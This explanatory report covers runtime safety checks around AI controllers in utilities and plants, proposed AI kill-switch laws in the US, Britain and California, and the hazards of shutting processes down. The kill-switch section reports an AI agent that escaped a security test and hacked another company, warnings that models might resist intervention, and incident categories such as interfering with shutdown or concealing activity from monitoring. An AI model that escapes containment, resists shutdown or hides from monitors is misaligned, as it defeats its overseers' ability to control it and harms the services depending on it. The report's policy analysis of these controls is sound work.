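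A safety filter corrects the AI's command instead of taking control away. In the tank example, it would raise the proposed 100 cubic metres an hour to 250, the lowest output that passes the check. That keeps more of the AI's savings, but it leaves the tank at the edge of the recoverable states, so the filter will have to correct the next command as well. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) lists chattering (rapid switching back and forth) as a drawback of filters. A drawback of Simplex is that the AI gets only as much freedom as engineers can certify for the fallback.

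### What the guarantee depends on

Damare and colleagues prove that a Simplex system stays safe for as long as it runs if three conditions hold:

- The plant starts in a recoverable state.
- The fallback keeps the plant safe from every state that the monitor treats as recoverable.
- The monitor hands over whenever the AI's command could make the plant unsafe during the next step, or unrecoverable at the end of it.

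The best argument for this approach is that none of these conditions concerns the AI. With Simplex, engineers don't need to prove that the AI always picks the right dose, or run impossibly long tests to show that it almost never fails. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) notes that methods for verifying new kinds of controller have historically arrived years or decades after the controllers. Runtime assurance lets a plant use a new controller before those methods exist.

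Engineers may not have to prove the fallback safe in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks while the system runs. In one case study, groups of F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions, even though the networks occasionally issued unsafe commands.

However, these proofs all apply to a model of the plant. Suppose customers use 1,300 cubic metres an hour on a hot day, but the monitor is still set for 1,000. At an output of 400 an hour, it lets the tank fall to about 1,600 before handing over control. The true shortfall is 900 an hour, so the tank drops to 250 even if the plant has the capacity to catch up. Designing for 1,300 every day would fix this, but the AI would have to keep 2,350 cubic metres in the tank instead of 1,600, and would save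 less on electricity.

Recent simulations show how the conditions can fail:

- **The equipment may be too weak.** In *Power System CBFs*, a filter for power grids cut the worst voltage violation during a moderate change in load by a factor of about 5.6, but could not eliminate it, because it could shift the equipment's settings only so far. After the loss of a generator it reduced the peak frequency violation by about 27 percent.

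*Power System CBFs* (2026) reports that in a third test the grid's own controls were enough and the filter never had to act. A filter also needs a margin for errors in its predictions, and that margin may not suit a new controller. In *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one fixed margin covered anywhere from 0.3 to 95 percent of errors, depending on which learned controller was running, so a plant that retrains its AI has to check the margin again. The filter may not cover every limit either. In the same work, a simulated drone never broke the limits that its filter protected, but it broke others on 12.6 percent of steps. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that a filter using the AI's corrupted sensor data can fail along with it, so the monitor at the dosing plant should have its own level gauge.

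### Google's cooling controller

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes an early industrial example of AI control with a fallback. In 2016 Google and its AI company DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for data-centre cooling. Operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort, so in 2017 the companies let the AI control the cooling directly.

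Every five minutes, the cloud-based system took readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and the system chose the combination with the lowest predicted use that met its safety constraints. It discarded low-confidence actions. It then checked the chosen actions against limits written by the operators. The data centre's own control system checked them against a separate set of limits before carrying them out.

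If the AI broke a safety constraint, the system switched automatically and smoothly to a neutral state. Operators could also exit AI control at any time, which returned the cooling to conventional on-site rules. Google kept the AI within a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, accepting smaller savings. Even so, the improvement in cooling efficiency over the historical baseline grew from 12 percent at launch to around 30 percent nine months later.

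Gamble and Gao describe a sensible design and a good saving, but they don't report how often the system fell back to the old rules or how often the local check rejected a command, so we can't tell how much the safeguards contributed. They also don't offer the kind of proof that Simplex requires. The hazard is also much smaller in their case, since an overheated server is less dangerous than poisoned water.

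*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count the system as a success for reinforcement learning without a public primary source to confirm it, although people often cite it as one. The survey instead counts a later experiment, in which Luo and colleagues tested a reinforcement learning controller in 2022 on the cooling of two commercial buildings. The controller saved 9 percent of the energy in one building and 13 percent in the other, and it kept to the comfort limits about as often as the conventional controllers did.

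### A reactor controller with and without a safety check

*Accelerating Nonlinear MPC by Behavior Cloning with Separated Timescales* (Beja-Battais, Grossetête and Vayatis, October 2026) measures what a safety check adds in a simulated pressurised water reactor that has to vary its power to follow demand. The controller decides when to add boron or water to the coolant, and has to keep the split of power between the top and bottom of the core within 5 percentage points of a target.

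An optimiser can do this well, but it can take up to a minute to make a single decision. The researchers trained neural networks to imitate it. They built four versions and trained each 20 times from different random starting points. They then ran each network alone and with a check that simulates the network's proposed commands over the next 30 minutes and calls the optimiser if those commands would break the limit. Each test run covered 48 hours, and the unfamiliar ones included sudden reversals in demand that the networks had never seen in training.

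| | Network alone | Network with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar runs that broke the limit | 2.6 to 6.4% | 0.1 to 0.2% |
| Unfamiliar runs that broke the limit | 74 to 90% | 1.3 to 1.5% |
| Control error in familiar runs (optimiser = 1) | 1.07 to 1.17 | 1.05 to 1.09 |
| Control error in unfamiliar runs (optimiser = 1) | 2.9 to 4.7 | 1.14 to 1.26 |

The results from the unfamiliar runs are more important. The network kept to the limit in about 97 percent of ordinary runs but broke it in three-quarters of the unfamiliar ones, a failure rate that ordinary test results would not predict. The check prevented nearly all of these violations while rejecting only about 3 percent of the network's proposals.

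The check also improved control, because the optimiser replaced some of the network's worst decisions. But it slowed the networks down. In familiar runs, the networks alone were about 15 times as fast as the optimiser, and with the check they were 6.8 times as fast.

The test was easier than a real plant would be in several ways. The researchers chose runs in which the optimiser could stay within the limit, so the fallback could always succeed. The check also relies on an accurate simulation of the reactor, and the simulated reactor in the test presumably followed the same equations. Beja-Battais and colleagues acknowledge that their version does not guarantee that a safe command will exist at the next step, a guarantee the recoverable state is meant to provide. In separate runs where even the optimiser broke the limit, the checked networks did about as badly.

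The fallback is also the slow, complicated part of this design, whereas in Simplex the fallback is the simple part. On a small computer inside a plant, an optimiser that needs a minute or more might produce its result too late. A utility that copied this design would benefit from keeping a simple conventional controller as a further backup.

Besides reducing speed, a filter can interfere with another goal that conflicts with its limit. Jüni, Montazeri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Building Heating Control and Demand-side Flexibility*, simulated an apartment whose heating must use less energy when the grid operator asks. Their filter calculates the average heating power that would use exactly the remaining energy allowance, such as 2 kilowatts when 6 kilowatt-hours remain for three hours, and adjusts the AI's commands to stay within the allowance. The apartment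 met every request from the grid and used less energy than with the AI alone, but its temperature left the comfort range slightly more often.

### What the standards and agencies allow

According to ISO/IEC, established functional safety standards mostly do not cover AI, and some forbid it. Its 2024 report considers three cases: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions for equipment that AI controls, and AI used to design safety systems. It is a technical report, so it informs engineers but doesn't set requirements.

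Putting conventional protection around an AI controller fits existing practice best. The AI is then part of ordinary control, and IEC 61511 limits the credit an assessor can give to ordinary control that doesn't meet the standard. The assessor can't assume fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, or about one in 11 years. The assessor can credit a protective function in the ordinary control system with reducing risk by a factor of 10 at most. The invented plant's limiter, which fails one time in ten, is at that maximum. A vendor's record of excellent performance would not change these limits.

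Putting AI inside the trip itself is much harder to justify. ISO/IEC points out that a learned model can miss rare but critical conditions if its training data did not cover them, and that a model that keeps learning drifts from the behaviour engineers tested. AI could instead provide an extra alarm alongside the conventional trip, where it might still recognise a hazard that no single sensor shows, such as a slow leak, and would not need to be certified.

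ISO/IEC is now working on a successor series, TS 22440. It registered the first part, "Requirements", as a project in May 2024. The second part will give guidance and the third will give examples. The comment period on a committee draft of the third part closed in April 2026. The series keeps the option of using conventional safety functions around a system that uses AI, and adds general considerations on how security threats can affect safety.

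In their joint guidance of December 2025, ASD's ACSC and its partners call for every process that uses AI to have a failsafe that returns it to traditional automation or manual control, so that the AI can fail without disrupting critical operations. They also want utilities to update their existing safety and incident procedures to cover the new ways AI can fail. They warn that when AI directly influences control, a problem can escalate before operators notice it, which is a good reason to make the handover automatic.

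The agencies let each utility choose its own thresholds for returning to control without AI. A threshold on performance alone would not have helped in the tank example, because the AI could forecast demand and electricity prices perfectly and still drain the tank too far. The utility has to work out how long its fallback needs to recover the plant, and set the handover point early enough to allow for that.

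## The case for a power to switch off the AI model

A trip protects only the plant it belongs to. The trip at the invented waterworks can stop a dosing pump, but it can't stop an AI agent in a distant data centre from breaking into dozens of other waterworks. Some politicians in the US and Britain therefore want a legal power to switch off the model itself, and a duty on companies to make that technically possible.

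### Why its backers want it

The main argument for a shutdown power is that every other safeguard can fail, so somebody must be able to stop a system that endangers essential services. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, points to the change from AI that answers questions to AI that takes actions. His examples in Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) include the control of transport systems. Lieu also warns that a powerful model might resist human intervention. He wants companies to be able to stop their models and the government to have clear authority to order them to do so.

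Thomas Kean Jr., a Republican congressman from New Jersey, introduced a separate bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, on 24 September 2026. It would require developers to install an emergency kill switch, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel and the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones support a similar power. Sobel worked on his proposal with the campaign group ControlAI, and in its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* he calls coordinated cyberattacks on critical infrastructure a serious threat for which the country is badly prepared.

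Their case grew stronger in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI agents had gone rogue during a security test and set off a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Rozen, 2026, *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*). The incident shows that a leading developer can fail to contain an agent, but it is weaker evidence for a new government power, because a company can already stop a model that runs on its own servers. Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND says in Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial" and can be as simple as unplugging a cable.

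Vermeer also gives probably the best reason for the power, that companies have little incentive to use a switch even when they have one. Suppose a model earns its developer $10 million a day, and leaving it on another day has a 1 percent chance of causing $2 billion of damage to utilities. The expected damage is $20 million, so the model should go off. But if the developer expects to pay only a quarter of the damage, it compares $5 million with $10 million and leaves the model on. An official who can order a shutdown doesn't lose the revenue. Some in the industry accept such a power, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark raised the idea of mandatory kill switches in September.

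### What the US bill would require

Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced their bill, H.R. 9917, on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would cover AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power at US cloud prices. It would impose duties on companies that operate such a system, offer it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), acting through CISA, would update these definitions every year. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses would be exempt.

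A chlorine-dosing model like the one at the invented plant costs far less than $100 million to train, so the bill wouldn't cover it. The bill could cover the large language model behind the plant's alarm assistant, but the duties would fall on the company that supplies the model. The law would affect most utilities only as customers who might lose a service.

Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, DHS would have to make rules that require each covered company to be able to:

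- stop the model from producing output
- end users' access to it
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk
- shut the model down

When DHS writes these rules, it must consider a graduated framework that matches measures to how severe and immediate the risk is. A company might first slow the model down or limit its computing power, then disable one of its capabilities, and suspend it only if that fails. The options also include moving an operation that depends on the model to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. This last option is the most valuable for a waterworks, but DHS doesn't have to include it in the rules.

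The duty to weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure similarly applies only when DHS makes the rules. For emergency orders, the bill requires only that the action be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. It doesn't expressly require officials to consider the hospitals and utilities that use a model before switching it off, though a careful official surely would.

DHS could issue an emergency order if, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, it determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. One kind is unintended conduct by the model that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage. Others are interference with a lawful shutdown, concealment from monitoring, and loss of control, where the model pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend. The bill gives disobeying instructions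 in a critical-infrastructure setting as an example of loss of control and sets no minimum harm. If an operator told the alarm assistant not to change any settings and it changed one, that might count as a covered incident even if the water stayed safe.

That is a low threshold, but DHS could act only after an incident had happened, not on a warning alone. The low threshold partly makes up for this, because a small early incident could justify an order before a large one occurs.

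A bigger problem is that DHS might not find out in time. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, but an attack on a utility could be over in hours. In AISI's July incident, stopping the agents took about an hour but noticing them took around three days, so faster detection would have helped far more than a faster shutdown.

A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and its records. It would also have to tell users, as far as practicable, how the order might affect them, and confirm to DHS that it had complied. DHS would verify compliance by audit or inspection and report to Congress. The bill doesn't require the company to notify users before the model is switched off, so a control room could first learn of the order when its AI assistant stops responding.

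The company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, and DHS would have five days to decide. The order would stay in force during this process, which could take up to a week, and the request would fail if DHS didn't reply. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill gives these rights only to the company that received the order, not to a utility that depends on its model.

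Fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions. A company that barely meets the revenue test earns about $1.4 million a day from its model, so defying an order would be foolish. One that earns $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day and might prefer to pay the fine for a while. DHS could then ask the Attorney General to take the company to court.

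The bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only incidents outside structured testing and only systems offered to third parties, but the Hugging Face breach began in an internal test of a model that OpenAI had not released. DHS could argue that the test ended when the agent reached another company's systems, because the bill defines red-teaming (testing by simulated attack) as taking place in a controlled environment. That argument wouldn't settle whether the bill covers an unreleased model.

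The bill also does not require models to be tested before release, although 5 Calls' *Support the AI Kill Switch Act*, a campaign page with text from ControlAI, says it does.

In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If it lapses then, he would have to reintroduce it, but he would be in a stronger position because Democrats will control the House and have elected him to their fourth-highest post there.

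### The British and Californian versions

Sobel's proposal, known as NC12, is an amendment to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Eleven other MPs sponsored it: seven Labour, two Conservative, one Plaid Cymru and one independent. The text, in UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, would allow regulations giving a minister the power to shut down data centres or AI systems running in them.

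The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a security or operational failure in an important computer network, and that the failure posed a catastrophic risk. Large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure would count. Like DHS, the minister could act before large-scale harm occurred, but would need evidence of a much more serious danger than one disobeyed instruction.

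NC12 also covers the practical arrangements in more detail than the US bill. Regulations would have to require data centre operators to install the necessary equipment, keep secure channels open to the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, an operator would have to report the incident and take steps to prevent another before restarting. The minister would have seven days to explain the decision to Parliament. The High Court could cancel or change the minister's enforcement measures and order compensation. But the amendment does not require the minister to weigh the harm that a shutdown could do to essential services, which is an odd omission when the power extends to whole data centres.

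ControlAI says NC12 could put the first definition of superintelligence into law. The amendment mentions superintelligent AI only in a list of dangers that ministers would have to report on every six months. Fortunately, a shutdown wouldn't depend on anyone deciding whether a model was superintelligent.

On 3 June 2026 Parliament's website still listed NC12 as awaiting consideration by the House of Commons. The government said on 11 September that it opposed a last-resort power. *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack by rogue AI* (Lloyd, 2026) quotes the Cabinet Office as saying that the country "cannot simply turn AI off". An amendment of this kind has little chance of passing without government support.

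California, by contrast, has moved toward a shutdown power. Governor Gavin Newsom's executive order of 18 September asked a panel of experts to consider a shutoff alongside independent audits, but did not require one, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. Two months later, the governor announced recommendations for mandatory safety standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). These go much further than the order. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that they would let state officials order the immediate shutdown of AI systems they consider dangerous.

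The recommendations had not become law by 23 November, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*. Congress could also limit what California does. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would stop states from adding new obligations on audits, incident reporting and risk disclosure. Broadband Breakfast doesn't list shutdown orders among those subjects, but an official deciding whether to issue one would rely on that kind of information. One of the bill's sponsors has since proposed letting states keep stricter rules. None of these proposals is in force, and existing laws that apply to AI in infrastructure, such as Montana's and the EU AI Act, work differently.

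### Where the switch can sit

Lieu's bill targets AI companies and Sobel's amendment targets data centres, but a model can also be stopped in other places. Feldgoise and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology describe levels ranging from chips and buildings to software and network connections. A different party has technical control at each level, and it isn't always the model's developer. Actions at the same level can also differ in scope. For example, an operator can disconnect one chip or an entire data centre.

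*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, sets out a ladder of responses that makes it clearer who would have to act. The table combines the two approaches and adds the likely side effects.

| What goes off | Who can do it | What else stops |
|---|---|---|
| One account | Developer or cloud provider | All other work on that account |
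| One capability of the model | Developer | Every customer's use of that capability |
| The whole model | Developer, on servers it controls | Every service that relies on the model, including other utilities' assistants |
| One chip or server | Data centre operator | Other programs on the same machine |
| A data centre | Data centre operator | Everything else that customers run there |
| Network links to the data centre | Internet carriers and exchanges | Other customers' connections |
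| Mains electricity | Power company or grid operator | Any equipment without backup power |

The right level depends on the incident. If a criminal is using a commercial model to attack a waterworks, the developer can close the account without shutting off the alarm assistant at a neighbouring waterworks. Feldgoise and colleagues say that stopping an agent that has left its contained environment without its operator noticing may require several broader measures at once, which takes more coordination. Before they could give a sensible order, officials would have to work out where the incident comes from, find the least disruptive action that would end it and reach whoever controls that switch. They would then have to check that the action worked.

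Another possibility is to build the control into the chips. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggests in Hall's article that each data-centre chip could need a message from the authorities every minute to keep running. This works like the power switch on the dosing pump, which opens if its cable breaks. It has the same drawback on a much larger scale, because a fault in the office sending the messages could stop every chip at once, including those running hospital software.

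### Misuse from abroad and models anyone can download

The Cabinet Office objects that blocking a model in Britain wouldn't stop people from misusing it elsewhere. Ministers have pointed instead to testing models before release. The objection is right about an attacker who rents computing power abroad, since a British order can't switch off a foreign data centre. Vermeer likewise calls a global cutoff almost impossible.

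But the objection doesn't cover every case. NC12 could stop an agent running in a British data centre, and Vermeer thinks local action could have been enough for the incidents so far. Testing a model before release also can't replace a way to stop it afterwards, because a rare failure may not appear until the model is in use.

A shutdown power would be harder to apply to open-weight models, because the developer cannot switch off copies that people have downloaded to their own computers. Congressman Ted Lieu calls these models "a difficult problem" and has acknowledged that his bill, as written, would not affect them. By AISI's measure, open models catch up with the hacking skill of closed ones in four to seven months, so a shutdown power over closed models could deny attackers the strongest tools for roughly that long. It would be much less useful against attackers for whom an older model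 is good enough.

### Slow courts and backup generators

Colgan and colleagues conclude that US authorities can't count on cutting the electricity as a last resort when a developer can't or won't stop a model. If officials decided today that an AI system had escaped its operator's control, neither federal nor state governments could lawfully cut its power quickly. To force an unwilling company to act, they would realistically have to go to court, which takes time.

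They illustrate this with an invented case. A mid-sized firm licenses an advanced model, adapts it into an agent for commercial cyber operations and runs it in rented data centre space. The agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals. The licence limits what the firm may build, but gives the developer no control over the adapted agent or the hardware.

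Lieu's bill would probably not help much in this case. The developer is large enough for the bill to cover, but can't switch off the firm's copy. The firm could switch it off, but is unlikely to earn $500 million a year from the agent. NC12 would work better, at least for a data centre in Britain, because the order would go to whoever runs the building.

A court order against the power company might not work either, because data centres have their own backup power. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. A site with two days of fuel could keep the model running for two days after the mains are cut, or longer if someone delivers more diesel. The authorities also have to know which building to cut off. Running a model takes much less computing power than training it, so the possible sites are smaller,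 more numerous and harder to find.

Colgan and colleagues still see a role for a power cut in a middle range of emergencies, where a moderately dangerous system runs on hardware that officials can identify. In a greater emergency, governments might ignore the legal obstacles. Colgan and colleagues criticize current proposals for concentrating on who should decide and neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision. That is somewhat unfair to the AI Kill Switch Act, which would make developers maintain a working switch, but the bill doesn't cover generators or rented buildings.

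### Who decides, and on what evidence

Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. The US bill is fairly specific on the first two points, naming the DHS secretary and listing the actions. It is vaguer about when to act, because an incident can range from one disobeyed instruction to a mass-casualty disaster.

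This matters because false alarms are likely to outnumber real emergencies. Say officials receive ten alarming reports a year, or 200 over 20 years, and only one is a true emergency. If they wrongly order a shutdown in just 5 percent of the other 199 cases, they will order about ten needless shutdowns for each justified one. When each order stops a model that thousands of businesses use, those mistakes could do more harm than the emergency. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the bill has already raised concerns about continuity for companies that depend on these models.

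Backers can fairly reply that a graduated response makes mistakes less harmful. If officials first suspend one account or slow the model down, a false alarm inconveniences a few users for a few hours, and investigators have time to find out what happened. That works for an incident that develops over days. But in a fast attack on a power grid, officials would have to choose between a broad shutdown based on little evidence and a narrow one that might come too late.

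Some of these choices can be made in advance. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School tells Hall that companies without the right policies "have no prayer in a kill switch system". For infrastructure, one of those policies should be to keep a list of which customers run essential services and whom to call at each of them at night. A developer may not have such a list, because a waterworks often buys its assistant from a software vendor that buys the model from someone else. Under the US bill's duty to notify users "to the extent practicable", the warning would then reach only the vendor, which would have to pass it on to the control room.

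## Whether stopping makes an infrastructure system safe

A control room with enough notice of a shutdown can prepare for it, but whether the shutdown makes anyone safer depends on what happens to the process when it stops. The four views first disagree here. Advocates of emergency shutdown assume that a plant has a safe state and that a person or a system can bring it there. Resilience engineers reply that for many services, the interruption is itself the accident. Each position is correct for some processes.

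### Three kinds of process

Some processes can stop at once. When the dosing pump at the invented waterworks loses power, the overdose ends within seconds and the pump stays safe without further action. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) recommends automatic shutdown whenever it is simple and cheap.

Other systems need a controlled run-down. Just after the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor stops, the fuel still gives off about 6 or 7 percent of its full-power heat. In a 3,000-megawatt reactor, that is roughly 200 megawatts, so the cooling pumps have to keep running. *Pandemic measures and chemical process safety*, a 2020 bulletin from the EU's Joint Research Centre, warns that a stopped chemical plant may still need power for cooling, ventilation and stirring, and nitrogen to keep explosive mixtures from forming. Tanks of refrigerated gas can also depend on customers using the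 gas at a steady rate, which keeps the pressure down.

In a third group of systems, which includes power grids, hospital oxygen supplies and air traffic control, the shutdown itself causes harm. The FAA could hold aircraft on the ground in November 2026, but controllers can't stop the ones already in the air.

| Kind of process | AI shutdown | Plant shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Can stop at once (a dosing pump) | Prevents further wrong commands, but the pump may keep running at its last rate | Removes the hazard within seconds |
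| Needs a controlled run-down (a reactor) | Safe only if another controller or the staff can manage the cooling | Stops the reaction, but cooling has to continue |
| Stopping is the harm (a grid, a hospital supply, air traffic control) | The service continues only if something else takes over in time | Causes the loss of service that everyone wanted to avoid |

Parts of the same site can differ in whether they can stop safely. At a waterworks, the dosing pump can stop at once, but the town's water supply can't stop without harming people. A full tank of treated water lasts six hours, so the whole works can stop for that long with almost no harm. After that, hospitals and homes run out of water. An electricity grid stores very little energy in comparison, so its operators have seconds to respond rather than hours.

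### Accidents during start-up and shutdown

A plant that stops usually has to restart, and restarting can be more dangerous than stopping. In *An Analysis of Common Causes of Major Losses*, insurance engineers Jarvis and Goddard (2017) examined 100 fires and explosions that each cost more than $50 million. They occurred at refineries, petrochemical works and similar sites between 1996 and 2015.

| What was happening at the plant | Losses |
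|---|---|
| Normal running | 36 |
| Start-up | 19 |
| Maintenance | 17 |
| Switching between pieces of equipment | 9 |
| An unplanned event, such as a power failure or equipment trip | 8 |
| Planned shutdown | 0 |
| Other infrequent or abnormal operation | 11 |

None of the 100 losses happened during a planned shutdown. Of the eight that followed an unplanned event, four began with a power failure and two with an equipment trip. In eight of the 19 start-up losses, pipes or vessels failed because changing conditions exposed weaknesses that steady running had not. Some of those pipes and vessels might have failed later anyway.

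These figures don't give the risk of a single start-up, because nobody counted the start-ups that went well. The sample also leaves out accidents that killed people but cost less than $50 million, and accidents with too little information to establish a cause. Jarvis and Goddard warn against treating it as a detailed statistical analysis. For judging shutdown, the most serious gap is that the sample includes accidents caused by restarts but not the accidents that trips prevented.

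Engineers often quote more dramatic numbers. The US Chemical Safety Board, or CSB, reports that incidents are five times as common during start-up as in normal operation, but its source is a 1995 handbook that relied on loss data published in 1992. It also reports that half of refinery incidents happen during start-ups, shutdowns and other infrequent events. That figure comes from Chemical Processing's *Tame Your Transient Operations*, an article by two ExxonMobil engineers, who took it from analyses published in 1998. They add that a typical plant spends less than 10 percent of its time in such operations. If it spends exactly 10 percent, the hourly incident rate is

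(50 / 10) ÷ (50 / 90) = 9

times the rate in normal running. But the category includes runaway reactions and emergency responses, when the plant was in trouble before anyone tried to stop it. The factor of nine therefore overstates the danger of stopping.

The share also depends on which accidents the analyst counts. *Process Safety Beacon* (2005), a safety bulletin from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, reports that the CSB had investigated 38 major incidents by 2005. Only three had happened during the start-up of continuous equipment, but those three killed 22 people.

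Two of the CSB's cases resemble what a utility might face after switching off an AI. At a Bayer pesticide plant in West Virginia in 2008, a vessel exploded during a restart after a control system upgrade, killing two workers. The company had not tested and calibrated the equipment first, or adequately trained the operators on the new controls. At First Chemical in Mississippi in 2002, a distillation column exploded five weeks after the plant shut it down. Workers thought they had isolated it, but steam leaking through valves had been heating 1,200 gallons of chemicals left inside.

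The risk of restarting limits how many needless trips a plant can tolerate. Suppose one restart in 5,000 at a refinery unit ends in a serious accident, and the trip prevents an accident that would otherwise happen once in 500 years. If an AI controller causes two needless trips a year, the restarts add 2/5,000, or 0.0004, accidents a year, while the trip prevents 0.002, so stopping is clearly worthwhile. At ten needless trips a year, the restarts cause as many accidents as the trip prevents. Restarting a dosing pump is far less dangerous than restarting a refinery unit, so a waterworks could tolerate many more needless trips.

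### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark, and some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of intersections, where other cars had to swerve around them.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation before they cross. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many cars requested confirmation at the same time that a backlog formed, and some waited long enough to add to the congestion.

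A queue like this builds quickly once requests exceed capacity. Suppose 20 remote workers each need 30 seconds per request, so they can answer 40 a minute. If 50 requests arrive every minute, the backlog grows by ten a minute. After ten minutes, 100 cars are waiting, and the next car to request help will wait two and a half minutes at its intersection. The company hasn't published the real figures or how many cars stalled.

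Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages. Standing still was sensible for a single uncertain car but a bad choice for a street full of them while police were directing traffic by hand and emergency crews were trying to get through. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that mobile networks were also down, and raises the prospect of hundreds of frozen robotaxis in an earthquake, flood or fire.

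Mission Local (2025) reported that a little after 7 p.m. the company announced it was suspending the service. The company told the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to depots in waves. This controlled run-down needed working AI, because switching off the driving software would have left stationary cars where they were and moving cars without a driver.

Waymo is now giving its cars more information about outages so that they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. That should shorten the queue, but it probably also means fewer human checks in unusual conditions, when a check is most likely to catch a mistake.

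### The Iberian blackout

Automatic disconnections, each meant to protect equipment, helped to bring down the whole grid in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls the blackout Europe's most severe in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage. None of the causes in the official investigation involves AI.

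Voltage on a grid depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment without doing useful work. Generators can hold the voltage down by absorbing some of it. When a generator disconnects, the grid loses that help, and the voltage rises for the others. The final collapse took 24 seconds:

1. At 12:32:57, generators producing 355 megawatts disconnected in Granada.
2. At 12:33:16, another 727 megawatts disconnected in Badajoz.
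3. One second later, 928 megawatts disconnected across five provinces.
4. At 12:33:19, the frequency was falling and the peninsula lost synchronism with the rest of Europe.
5. At 12:33:21, the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnected.

The grid's automatic defence plans then cut off customers, as designed. This helps when there is too little generation, but the problem here was excessive voltage. Cutting off customers doesn't fix that, and it leaves lines lightly loaded, which pushes the voltage up further.

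The panel found no single root cause. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt network to run at up to 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal, so the voltage had little room to rise before generators disconnected. Many generators had protection settings that broke the rules or didn't suit the grid. Many renewable plants kept their reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, so they didn't respond to the rising voltage.

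The generators did need protection, because high voltage can destroy a transformer, and replacing one takes far longer than restarting a grid. But a generator that disconnects too early to protect itself makes conditions worse for the generators still connected. Engineers therefore have to choose trip limits with the whole grid in mind, and protection settings are one of the main subjects of ENTSO-E's recommendations.

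Human operators also had a remedy, shunt reactors, but could not connect them all before the collapse. These coils absorb reactive power, and in Spain staff switch them by hand. The operators had disconnected some earlier, when oscillations lowered the voltage, and at 12:32 only about 58 percent of the capacity was connected.

### Why people struggle to take over

Many safety plans end with a person taking control. Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation removes the practice this person needs. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with few adjustments, but skills like this decline without use. After years of only watching screens, an expert may overshoot and correct repeatedly, as a beginner does. Yet operators usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which takes more skill than routine operation.

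An operator who takes over suddenly from an automatic system also needs to know the plant's current state. Operators who ran a plant by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but a sudden takeover leaves no time for this. Watching the screens is a poor substitute, since even motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. A good automatic controller can also compensate for a developing fault until the fault is too large to control, so the operator sees nothing unusual until late.

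Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automated plants may need the most operator training. Clarke (2022) makes a similar point in *The Hazards of Transient Operations* about modern refineries, where people can work for years without seeing an emergency or a restart. Clarke proposes yearly tests on emergency procedures and a drill on each main scenario at least every three years. K-water's plants could face the same problem within a decade, as operators who once set doses from laboratory tests retire.

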